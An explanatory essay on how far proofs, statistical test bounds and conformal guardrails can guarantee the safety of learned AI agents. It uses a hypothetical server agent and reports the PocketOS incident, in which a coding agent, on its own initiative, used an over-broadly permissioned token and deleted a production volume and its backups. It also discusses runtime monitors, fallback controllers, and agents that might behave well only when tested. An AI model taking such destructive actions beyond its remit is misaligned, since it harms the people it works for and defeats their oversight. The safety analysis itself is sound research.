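# Do quantitative safety guarantees for learned systems cover failures nobody specified?

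## What a safety guarantee states and what an unspecified failure is

A quantitative safety guarantee limits how often a system violates a given specification under stated assumptions, either by proof or by a probability bound with a stated confidence. The specification is the rule for which behaviours or outcomes count as failures. People may write it as a formula or in plain words, or train a classifier on labelled examples to apply it. Engineers already hold jet engines and nuclear reactors to such numerical standards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that AI could have similar standards, but acknowledges that methods cannot yet support strong claims about the most advanced systems.

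Learned systems get their behaviour from training on data instead of from rules a programmer writes. The failure that matters most in such a system may be one that nobody defined, foresaw or tested. Whether a proof or a bound can cover that failure depends on exactly what the guarantee asserts and on what "nobody specified it" means, which people often leave vague.

### The general form of a guarantee

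Suppose a company lets an AI agent administer its servers. The agent is a language model that can run commands, and it must never delete customer records. A guarantee about this agent has the following form:

*Under assumptions A, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that the system violates specification S on inputs from distribution D is at most ε.*

Or, for an input x:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{the system violates } S \text{ on } x] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\delta, \text{ given } A.$$

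Here S is "the agent deletes no customer record". An input x is what the agent starts from, such as a request and the state of the servers, and D describes how often each kind of input occurs. The number ε is the highest failure rate the guarantee allows. If ε is 0.001 and the agent handles 500 tasks a day, the guarantee allows one deletion every two days on average.

The number δ is the maximum probability that the testing procedure produces a false bound. This can happen because testers see a finite sample of tasks, which may by chance contain hardly any of the dangerous ones. With δ = 0.05, the procedure produces a false bound at most 5% of the time over repeated samples. The agent's future behavior is described by ε, so a tiny δ is not reassuring when ε is large.

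Everything else goes into A: that the testers drew their tasks independently, that the agent will meet the same D after release, and that the logs are accurate. If one of these assumptions is false, the guarantee no longer applies, even though it hasn't been refuted. This leaves the company's customers in much the same position as a refutation would.

Guarantees of this form are still rare for language-model agents. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks. Later the same year Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, offered one. They place a filter between the agent and its tools, and engineers describe the situation at each step by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether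 an irreversible call has already run. Their S is that the agent never enters an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Their A has four numbered parts:

1. The yes-or-no facts and the chosen action tell you everything relevant about what happens next.
2. Unsafe states are permanent.
3. The agent can always stop safely.
4. The environment responds in the same way whichever model issued the call.

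Given these, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, any model behind the filter reaches an unsafe state with probability at most ε. The bound holds for the worst model that the filter admits, and the probability of reaching an unsafe state is taken over the environment's responses, not over a distribution D of tasks.

The theorem also needs a list of the possible outcomes of each tool call. Adding impossible outcomes to the list only loosens the bound, but leaving out a possible one breaks the guarantee. The theorem can therefore cover a hazard that never appeared in the logs, provided somebody put it on the list.

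### Proofs, bounds and estimates

When the guarantee is a proof over all inputs, the claim holds for every input however rare, so D no longer matters and both ε and δ are zero. The guarantee then depends entirely on S and A, and the *Singapore Consensus* accordingly describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee *given specified assumptions*. For the server agent, one might prove that a permission layer never lets a delete command through to the customer database. The proof would apply to the real system only to the extent that it described the permission layer and the database accurately.

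A proof can also be about a probability. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe when its input follows a given distribution. The final range has no sampling error, so δ is zero, but the guarantee again involves D and ε. If real inputs follow a different distribution, the calculation is still correct for D, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the network in deployment.

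With a frequency bound from tests, δ does real work. Say testers run the agent on 1,000 tasks drawn independently from D, and it deletes nothing. An estimator is a procedure that turns data into an estimate of a failure probability, and the simplest one, the observed rate, gives zero. Nobody should believe that the true rate is zero. An agent that fails with probability p on each task gets through all 1,000 with probability

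$$(1-p)^{1000},$$

which is 5% when p is about 0.003. So the 95% upper bound is 0.3%. An estimate can fall on either side of the truth; an upper bound is a value that the true failure probability exceeds only with a stated small chance. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events, and the arithmetic bears this out: a fault that strikes once in 10,000 tasks would escape these 1,000 tests about nine times in ten.

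Treating an estimate as if it were a bound is a mistake with practical consequences. In a file-system sandbox, Baheri and Wei compared their filter with a baseline that plugged in estimated probabilities as though they were the true ones. The logs did not contain one of the hazards. The baseline certified safety and then failed, while the filter's bound held. (Seven different agents also got through 1,050 episodes behind the filter with no unsafe outcome. Taken as a bare test, that run would support a bound of just under 0.3%, and only if one pretends that the episodes were independent draws from a single population. The theorem has to supply the rest.)

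Sampling luck is not the only gap between an estimate and a bound. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), which deals with AI that acts in the physical world, writes the bound as a sum:

$$\text{failure probability} \le \text{sample average} + \text{environment error} + \text{policy error} + \text{sampling error}.$$

The environment error comes from modelling the surroundings inaccurately, and the policy error comes from differences between the system as tested and the system as it behaves. More test runs reduce only the sampling error. A team that reports the sample average plus the sampling error is assuming that the environment and policy errors are zero, even if it doesn't say so.

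A Bayesian probability is instead a degree of belief, which the analyst can attach to a single command rather than a long run of tasks. The analyst starts from a prior, a weighting of hypotheses about how the world works, and updates it on the data. If the prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after the 1,000 clean tests the probability that the next task ends in a deletion is 1 in 1,002. The analyst is also 95% sure that the failure rate is below 0.3%. That figure nearly matches the frequency bound, but it depends on the prior. So A must include the prior, and usually also realizability, the assumption that the true account of the world is among the hypotheses considered.

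Some proposals use one name for several of these forms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses "guaranteed safe AI" for guarantees ranging from proofs for all inputs to upper-bound estimates that converge as computation grows. Such an estimate can still be too low when the company reads it.

The symbols also vary between papers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which describes a scheme for certifying AI systems by testing, uses δ for the tolerated failure probability and ε for the range of operating conditions. A reader who assumes these symbols mean the same thing as in other papers will misread the certificate.

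### Three things "unspecified failure" can mean

Suppose the server agent is asked to free some disk space. It issues no delete command itself, but it edits a nightly clean-up script, which then deletes the customer records. This is an *unforeseen route*, a way of reaching a forbidden outcome that nobody anticipated. The deletion still violates S, as long as S is about outcomes. If the company had instead written "the agent issues no delete command on the customer database", the agent would have satisfied the specification.

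Something close to this happened at PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental companies. By its founder's account, a coding agent working in a staging environment ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it on its own. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent used an access token that was intended for a limited function but had broad permissions, and a single call deleted a storage volume and the backups on it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as 24 April and the model as Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. Presumably anyone at PocketOS would have called losing the database a failure if asked the day before, but they seem to have overlooked the token's broad permissions.

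Blocking known unsafe routes may not help much if others remain open. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions. A filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These figures come from one study on one benchmark and may not hold elsewhere.

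Now suppose that the agent deletes nothing but emails the customer records to an outsider. This is an *unlisted harm*, a harm that the specification does not count as a failure. Every record is still in place, so S holds, and even a flawless proof with ε = 0 is compatible with the leak. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) sets out the engineering usage, in which a failure is an inability to perform a required function within specified limits. By that definition, the agent has not failed. Khlaaf argues that safety work has to begin from harms, including those that a system causes while meeting its specification.

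The company can add "and sends no records outside" to S once somebody has thought of it. It could also choose a much broader S, such as "does nothing that a competent reviewer would call harmful", which the email would probably violate. People disagree about how broad a specification can get before nobody can apply it reliably.

In the remaining case, the company installs a new storage system after testing has finished. The archive command copied records on the old system, but on the new one it moves them and erases the originals after thirty days. The agent uses the command as before, and a month later the records are gone. This is an *unmodelled condition*, a circumstance in use that lies outside the tested inputs or the world model (a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings). S counts the loss as a failure, and the command was familiar. The error is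 in A, which assumed the old storage system. *Bounding the Black Box* states this limit explicitly. Its certificate covers a defined operating domain, and it leaves inputs from outside that domain to a separate check at runtime.

The cases can overlap, since a new storage system may well open a new route, but they are worth distinguishing because the phrase "unknown unknowns" covers both. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for failure modes that have not surfaced in testing, and its method needs a function that determines whether any given output contains a failure. A new way of deleting records can be an unknown unknown in this sense, but the leaked email is one only if the function flags it.

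### Why learned systems make the question sharper

Nobody lists every failure of ordinary software either, but somebody wrote it, so reviewers can go through the design and ask what happens when each part misbehaves. In a twenty-line backup script, for example, a reviewer can find the line that deletes files.

Established assurance methods rely heavily on this. *SoK* (2026) examines how evaluations under the Common Criteria (an international standard for the security of IT products) go wrong. In the usual procedure it describes, the claim is a list of items such as protocol versions and key sizes, and the tester checks each one. A machine-learning component's behaviour is a learned function with no such list to check against, and its typical failures are found through discovery. The study finds it unclear what a requirement for a classifier should assert. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization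 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the related observation that traditional hazard analysis did well with systems that are mostly deterministic, do not learn and have explicitly programmed objectives.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the trouble lies in showing that an implementation meets its specification. Engineers do this largely by understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, and they seldom have that understanding of learned behaviour. The server agent's weights, for example, contain no line of code for deleting records that reviewers could inspect. The agent can also use any command that the servers accept, so the reviewers cannot rely on a short list of things it might do.

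Learned systems differ from conventional software partly in degree. Khlaaf notes that large conventional software has grown complex enough to look non-deterministic, and Li, Hays and colleagues draw their comparison only with small, self-contained programs, qualifying it with a "perhaps". Still, a team with a million lines of code has a design to argue about, while the team with the server agent has to work from training data, a set of instructions and whatever it has seen the agent do.

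### A correct estimator and a safe system

Suppose the estimator correctly puts the agent's failure rate at 0.3%. The agent still deletes customer records in three of every thousand tasks. Predictions are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, whether the predicted failure rate is high or low.

The number improves safety only if somebody acts on it. One way is to use a guardrail, which blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The guardrail has to work and still let the agent do its job. Baheri and Wei call a filter that permits only stopping "safe and useless", and point out that its bound is always zero.

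*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of accident research to argue that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the harm comes from how the components and the people around them interact. An accurate estimator is only one component. It can send a correct warning, but the records will still be lost if the engineer has already dismissed forty warnings that night and dismisses this one too.

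### Four views

Researchers disagree about how far a guarantee can extend past what its makers foresaw, and most of them lean towards one of four positions.

- Dalrymple and colleagues look to proof over a world model, which would cover every route to a forbidden outcome that the model allows, imagined or not.
- Advocates of statistical testing, such as Li, Hays and colleagues, hold that testers can bound the chance of failures they have never seen, provided an assessor would recognise one on seeing it.
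- Advocates of cautious Bayesian prediction want a system that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action, including harms that nobody wrote down.
- On the view that one can draw from Bloomfield and Rushby, a guarantee ends at its specification, and protection against anything else depends on the work of finding hazards in the first place.

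## The view that proof over a world model covers every route to a forbidden outcome

No number of clean test runs can show that the server agent cannot fail. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want proofs for this reason. They point out that evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. More testing might not help much, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Using powerful AI will also create situations that no tester has seen.

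Proponents of this view compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Later engineers, working with better theory, got the rate below 0.4% per decade. A structural engineer can calculate that a bridge will carry a load nobody has yet driven across it. Proponents hope that a proof could similarly cover AI failures that nobody has tested for or thought of.

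### World model, specification and verifier

Under the proposal, an AI system's outputs take effect only after a verifier has approved them. The AI itself can stay a black box, and it doesn't matter how its developers trained it. The formal version has these parts:

- A *world model* $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and over what the AI observes.
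- A *safety specification* $\varphi$ takes a policy $\pi$ (the rule by which the AI picks its actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1.
- A *verifier* computes or estimates $\varphi(\pi, m)$.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer lies in a permitted range. For the server agent, $\varphi$ could be the probability that a customer record disappears within a year, and the permitted range could be anything below one in a million.

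Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, the specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. The world model should include all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and overapproximate them conservatively "if feasible".

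A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. The argument that a proof covers unforeseen routes depends on such a model, but the definition only recommends one. A system could meet the definition with a world model that leaves out something the real servers do.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the server agent.

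| Level | World model | For the server agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions sit in the training data | Whatever the agent picked up in training |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts from old logs what a command will do |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already have | A system that writes candidate programs describing the servers |
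| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A description of permissions, scripts and storage that administrators have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | The same description, with a proof that the hardware behaves accordingly |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The permission layer answers 'denied' to every delete command" |

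A Level 3 model may be sound, but only if the auditors missed nothing that matters. There is little reason to expect a Level 1 model to be sound, because it learns what usually happens. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes the related point that the learned models roboticists and self-driving researchers use predict well but often leave out the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies that a safety argument needs.

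Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. "The agent deletes no customer record" would be Level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that engineers can express formally. A rule in plain English that a black-box AI interprets is only Level 2, even though it may cover far more cases. Nobody has a Level 7 specification, which would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts.

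The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least Level 8 for a strong guarantee. At that level, the verifier can stop at any time and measure how much of the space of possibilities it hasn't covered. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the failure probability, and a proof that this probability is zero is a special case. Running the agent on 1,000 test tasks would reach Level 3 at most, however well the testers designed the tasks.

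### How a proof covers a route nobody imagined

Let $R$ be the set of everything the real servers and agent could do, $M$ the set of everything the model allows, and $F$ the set of behaviours that end in the forbidden outcome. The argument is then short:

$$R \subseteq M \quad\text{and}\quad M \cap F = \varnothing \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R \cap F = \varnothing .$$

Suppose the world model allows every real behaviour. If the verifier proves that no behaviour the model allows reaches the forbidden outcome, then no real behaviour reaches it either, and nobody has to list the routes. Whoever builds the model has to establish that it does allow every real behaviour.

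Engineers can establish the first premise one step at a time, even though it concerns every possible behaviour. They check that the model starts in a state matching the real one, and that for each kind of action the model allows every result the real action could have. It follows by induction that every real run, however long, has a matching run in the model. If the agent has 50 kinds of command and takes ten steps, there are $50^{10}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{17}$, and no team will think through more than a tiny fraction of them. The team only has to describe the 50 commands, but each description must hold in every state the servers could be in.

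In practice, the verifier looks for an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every allowed step, and rules out the forbidden outcome while it holds. For the server agent, a natural candidate is "no process that the agent can influence has permission to delete customer records". Nobody at the company had thought of the nightly clean-up script as a way to lose the database, but according to the administrators' description, the script has permission to delete any file and the agent is allowed to edit it. The invariant therefore fails at the start, and the verifier can return a counterexample in which the agent edits the script and the script deletes the records that night. The administrators remove the script's access to the customer database and run the verifier again. If the proof now succeeds, it covers every edit the agent could make to the script, including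 edits nobody has imagined.

PocketOS shows how much a proof depends on how the world model describes the system. A model that included only the access token's intended use would have been unsound, and a proof over it would have been worthless. If the model had included the token's actual permissions, an attempted proof would have turned up the deletion as a counterexample before anyone ran the agent. To build that model, the administrators would have needed to know what the tokens could do, but not to foresee that an agent would go looking for them.

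The proof doesn't cover the leak of the emailed records, because that leak isn't in $F$. A better model wouldn't help unless the specification also changed. Definition 3.1 requires the model to include only effects relevant to the specification, so the company can leave out where copies of records go. The verifier might then be unable to express the leak, let alone forbid it.

A partial remedy is for the company to list the changes the agent is allowed to make (it may delete files in the temporary folder and write to its own log) and forbid everything else that the model represents. Sending an email would then violate the specification, even if nobody had thought about leaks. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications of this general kind, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. However, the agent can then no longer send the emails it ought to send. If the company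 permits email in general, it must again specify which emails are harmful.

### Possibilities without probabilities

Some parts of the world, such as human behaviour, are too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose *nondeterminism* instead. The model gives a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to check that the specification holds for all of them.

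Suppose the server agent can ask an on-call engineer to approve a risky command. In a probabilistic model, the engineer might refuse bad requests 99% of the time. That figure could be wrong, or become wrong if the agent learned to phrase its requests persuasively. A nondeterministic model specifies only that the engineer may approve, refuse or ignore the request. This is almost certainly true, but it means the proof can't rely on the engineer's judgement, so the servers have to be safe even if the engineer approves everything.

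The same choice arises for mechanical failures. In an example from the paper, two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$, which is one in 10,000 when $n = 100$. Without assuming independence, the best bound is one in 100, because the components might always fail together. This bound is a hundred times weaker, but it still holds when a flood can ruin the main disk and the backup at once.

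Adding possibilities to the model can't make it unsound, but it can make it useless. If the model allows for the engineer doing anything after any message, it includes the possibility that a routine status report prompts the engineer to wipe the database, so no message is provably safe. Silence isn't provably safe either if the engineer might wipe the database unprompted. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on these methods, Nora Ammann mentions specifications that bound the probability of harm relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. These would solve the problem with silence, because an agent wouldn't fail for what the engineer would have done anyway. They wouldn't help with the status report, because the model still allows for the report itself prompting the engineer to wipe the database.

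The remaining option is to narrow the set, and there are two ways to do this. One is to assume that a status report won't lead an engineer to wipe a database, which is reasonable but adds an assumption. The other is to change the servers so that, for instance, deleting the database requires two people and a one-day delay. The company can then prove something useful without assuming anything about human behaviour. I suspect this is one reason why the more convincing examples in this literature tend to involve access controls and machinery, and why critics doubt anyone could build a sound and useful model of human psychology.

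Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty. Any approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least lets others inspect them. They also argue that an AI has to be able to carry out complicated plans reliably before it is seriously dangerous, and that sufficiently accurate models must therefore be possible. This last reply seems to me the weakest, because an agent carrying out a plan can change course when something surprises it, while a proof has to allow for the surprise in advance.

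### Certificates for neural networks

Many results in the large literature on proofs about neural networks certify that a network's output doesn't change when its input moves by less than a stated distance. These are not guarantees about outcomes, though they are easy to mistake for them.

A toy case shows how the calculation goes. A network takes two readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and approves an action when $y$ is positive, where

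$$y = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2) - \max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, $y$ is 1. Suppose each reading can be off by up to 0.1. The first term then lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7, so $y$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4. The network approves throughout this range, and the certificate covers infinitely many inputs that nobody ran. The true range is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.2, because the two terms move together and the calculation ignores this. The calculation is therefore a sound overapproximation, and like any other it can fail to prove something that is true. With readings off by up to 0.3, it gives a range from −0.2 to 2.1 and certifies nothing, although the real minimum is 0.4 and the network would still have approved every time. In a network with many layers, this extra width can build up from layer to layer, and removing it takes a lot of computation.

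*Randomized smoothing* avoids looking inside the network. One adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times over and takes the label the network gives most often. If that label has probability at least $p$ under the noise, with $p$ above one half, then moving the input by a distance $r$ can reduce its probability to no less than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

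where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label therefore stays the most common one as long as $r$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16. Since $p$ has to come from samples, $\delta$ returns: if the network gives the expected label on all of 688 noisy copies, one can say with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99.

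In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with each colour value between 0 and 1, an attacker could change a single colour value from 0 to 1 and stay inside the radius of 1.16. But brightening the whole image by one step on the usual 256-level scale, which no one would notice, moves it a distance of about 1.52, outside the radius.

These certificates give real guarantees about inputs nobody tested, but they don't establish that the original label was right. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can be certified to make the same mistake on every nearby input. In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the certificates concern the relation between inputs and outputs, while safety usually concerns the relation between inputs and outcomes, which requires a world model. Certifying an agent that works with text is harder still, because no obvious distance measure puts a harmless request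 close to its paraphrases and far from a malicious one.

Learned components can still be useful inside a larger proof. Ammann describes *neural certificates*, in which a network learns a mathematical function whose existence would imply that a system is stable or safe. Finding such a function may be very hard, but checking one is much easier. A small, trusted program can do the checking, so the network that proposed the function does not have to be trusted.

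### When the world model is wrong

A perfect proof over an imperfect model leaves some risk, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for it. Engineers have proved that a policy satisfies the specification for $n$ steps in the model. At each step the model is wrong about the real world with probability at most $\varepsilon$, given that it has been right so far. Then

$$\Pr[\text{the specification holds in reality}] \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

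With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this comes to $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. If a model is right 99.9% of the time at each step, the proof supports only about 37% assurance after 1,000 steps. In the remaining 63% of cases the proof guarantees nothing, though records aren't necessarily lost, since the model may be wrong about something harmless.

For 99% assurance over the same 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ has to be about one in 100,000. If the engineers estimate $\varepsilon$ by comparing the model with the servers, the same arithmetic applies as in testing, and they need about 300,000 independent steps without a discrepancy to claim that bound with 95% confidence. They can avoid this only if they have another reason to trust the model, such as having designed the servers themselves. The bound also has to hold at every step, and it fails on the day the company replaces its storage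 system, because the model is then certain to be wrong about the archive command.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore don't rely on the proof alone. They want a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicted and disables the AI when the two diverge. Disabling the AI can itself be dangerous, for example when it is controlling a moving car, so they add a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup has a smaller specification to meet and a world model that assumes less about the road.

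Control engineers combine these parts by letting the advanced controller, which may be a learned system nobody understands, run only while the backup could still recover from anything the model allows in the next step or two. They then have to prove only that the backup works and that the switch to it comes in time, not that the advanced controller is safe over the long run. For the server agent, the backup could be a short program that revokes the agent's credentials and restores the last snapshot of the database. The agent could then do almost anything to the live database, as long as it couldn't change or delete the snapshot. This fallback would have failed at PocketOS, which kept its backups on the same volume they were meant to restore.

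The monitor has limits too. In the storage example, a nightly check that the archived records still exist will match the model's predictions for a month, and then find the records gone. To catch the error in time, the monitor has to check the new system's retention setting, and someone must have decided that retention settings are worth monitoring. So monitoring helps with unmodelled conditions when they show up early in something the monitor observes. It may do nothing for the emailed records, because the model could have predicted the email correctly.

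Another option is to approve the agent only for a limited period and verify it again before the next one. This makes each proof easier, and the assurance calculated above is about 0.90 over 100 steps. But over ten such periods it falls back to 0.37, unless someone checks the model as well as the policy between periods.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original aim was to show frontier AI doing valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Nine teams began work on applications in 2025. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes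 a team that wanted to use learned agents to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid, where operators have so far been unwilling to adopt such agents without safety guarantees.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would drop the competition for an £18 million machine-learning effort. Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now expected many of the capabilities it was meant to develop to arrive without the funding. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications work on physical systems but let existing projects finish. ARIA also conceded that one of its founding hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available, had proved false. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that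 timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

The money now goes mainly to tools for formal modelling and proof, and to cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software whose key properties have machine-checked proofs, with AI doing much of the proving. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a next deadline of 31 October 2026. ARIA also says it is already funding eight cybersecurity projects.

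HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent for this work. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of proving scaled poorly with the size of the system, though AI could plausibly change that. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann acknowledges that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard.

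But the proof is now about an ordinary program, such as a firewall, and doesn't cover the AI that may have written it. The grid project was closer to the original proposal, because its learned agents were to act on the world under a guarantee. Ammann still lists such systems among the programme's aims, with engineers certifying a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together. The results ARIA has described so far are more preliminary. One team, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA doesn't appear to have published a finished demonstration of a learned system working under a quantitative safety guarantee. ARIA says it changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change isn't evidence that the mathematics failed. But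 the programme hasn't yet shown that the mathematics works outside software.

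## The view that testing covers any failure an assessor would recognise

A tester can do without a model of the servers. She gives the agent a task in a copy of the company's systems and afterwards looks at what happened. If customer records are missing, the run counts as a failure, whether the agent typed a delete command, edited the clean-up script or took a route that nobody has understood to this day. (She does have to let a night pass before looking, because the script runs at night.)

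Advocates of statistical testing, such as Li, Hays and colleagues, rely on people being better at recognising disasters than at foreseeing them. Under the broad specification, which forbids anything a competent reviewer would call harmful, the emailed records also count as a failure, but only if somebody checks the outgoing mail, because testing doesn't count harms that assessors miss.

### Counting failures

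The upper bound of 0.3% after 1,000 clean tasks is one case of a general rule. If $p$ is the probability that the agent fails, by any route at all, on a task drawn from $D$, the 95% bound after $n$ independent clean tasks comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is therefore 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

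Here $p$ is the total probability over all routes, so the bound can cover routes that nobody has imagined. Suppose there are a thousand routes to losing the records, each with a chance of one in a million per task. In 3,000 tasks, the testers have only a 0.3% chance of seeing any particular one. But together the routes have a probability of 0.1% per task, which gives the testers a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

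The tasks have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 scripts and ran each one 100 times, they may have learned little more than they would have from 30 tasks, and the bound for 30 tasks without a failure is about 10%.

Agents do fail in tests, and then the same reasoning needs a longer sum. After $k$ failures in $n$ tasks, the upper bound is the $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

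$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

With $k = 0$, this is the zero-failure bound. With three failures in 3,000 tasks, the observed rate is 0.1% and the upper bound is about 0.26%. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* adds a lower end, the rate at which that many or more failures would be surprising, and splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two ends. For three failures in 3,000 tasks, it runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. It has at least its stated confidence for any number of tasks because it uses exact binomial probabilities.

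### Setting a guardrail with conformal risk control

The company can also use test results to set a guardrail that blocks any proposed action whose estimated risk score is above a threshold. The scores may be badly calibrated, but *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to choose the threshold so that the average loss stays below a target however bad they are. The guardrail has to block more actions when the scores are bad.

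The company first collects $n$ *calibration cases*, which are proposed actions whose consequences assessors have judged. Let $\lambda$ be how cautious the guardrail is, so that a higher $\lambda$ blocks more. The loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the guardrail would let a harmful action through in case $i$, and 0 otherwise. The company then picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

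where $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss over the calibration cases, $B$ is the largest loss a case can have and $\alpha$ is the target. With 999 calibration cases, a target of 1% and $B = 1$, this becomes

$$\frac{\text{losses} + 1}{1000} \le 0.01,$$

so the guardrail may let through at most 9 harmful actions among the 999. The extra 1 stands for the next case, which the method treats in advance as a loss.

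To prove the guarantee, suppose the company could see all 1,000 cases, including the next one, and chose the least cautious setting with an average loss of at most 1%. If the cases are exchangeable, the next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss is also at most 1%. The company can't actually see the next case, but by assuming its loss will be as large as possible, it chooses a setting at least as cautious as the one it would have chosen if it could. More caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most 1%.

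This argument assumes exchangeability, a bounded loss, and monotonicity, meaning that the loss never rises as the guardrail gets stricter. The most cautious setting must also meet the target, which it does if blocking everything is harmless. Exchangeability fails if the servers change after calibration. Monotonicity is easier to overlook. If an agent is moving records between disks, a stricter guardrail might block the riskier-looking step that writes the new copies but still let the agent erase the old ones, so the extra caution causes the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum $B$, whatever the target. Assigning each setting the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but the guardrail then blocks far too much unless the loss is already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk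 Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) is one of the more recent attempts to deal with losses that violate this condition.

The 1% is an average over both the draw of the calibration cases and the next action, with no separate $\delta$ for the chance of an unlucky draw. A company with an unlucky set of calibration cases could have a guardrail whose true rate is 2% and not know it. It could run a fresh test and use Clopper–Pearson to bound that particular guardrail's rate with a stated confidence.

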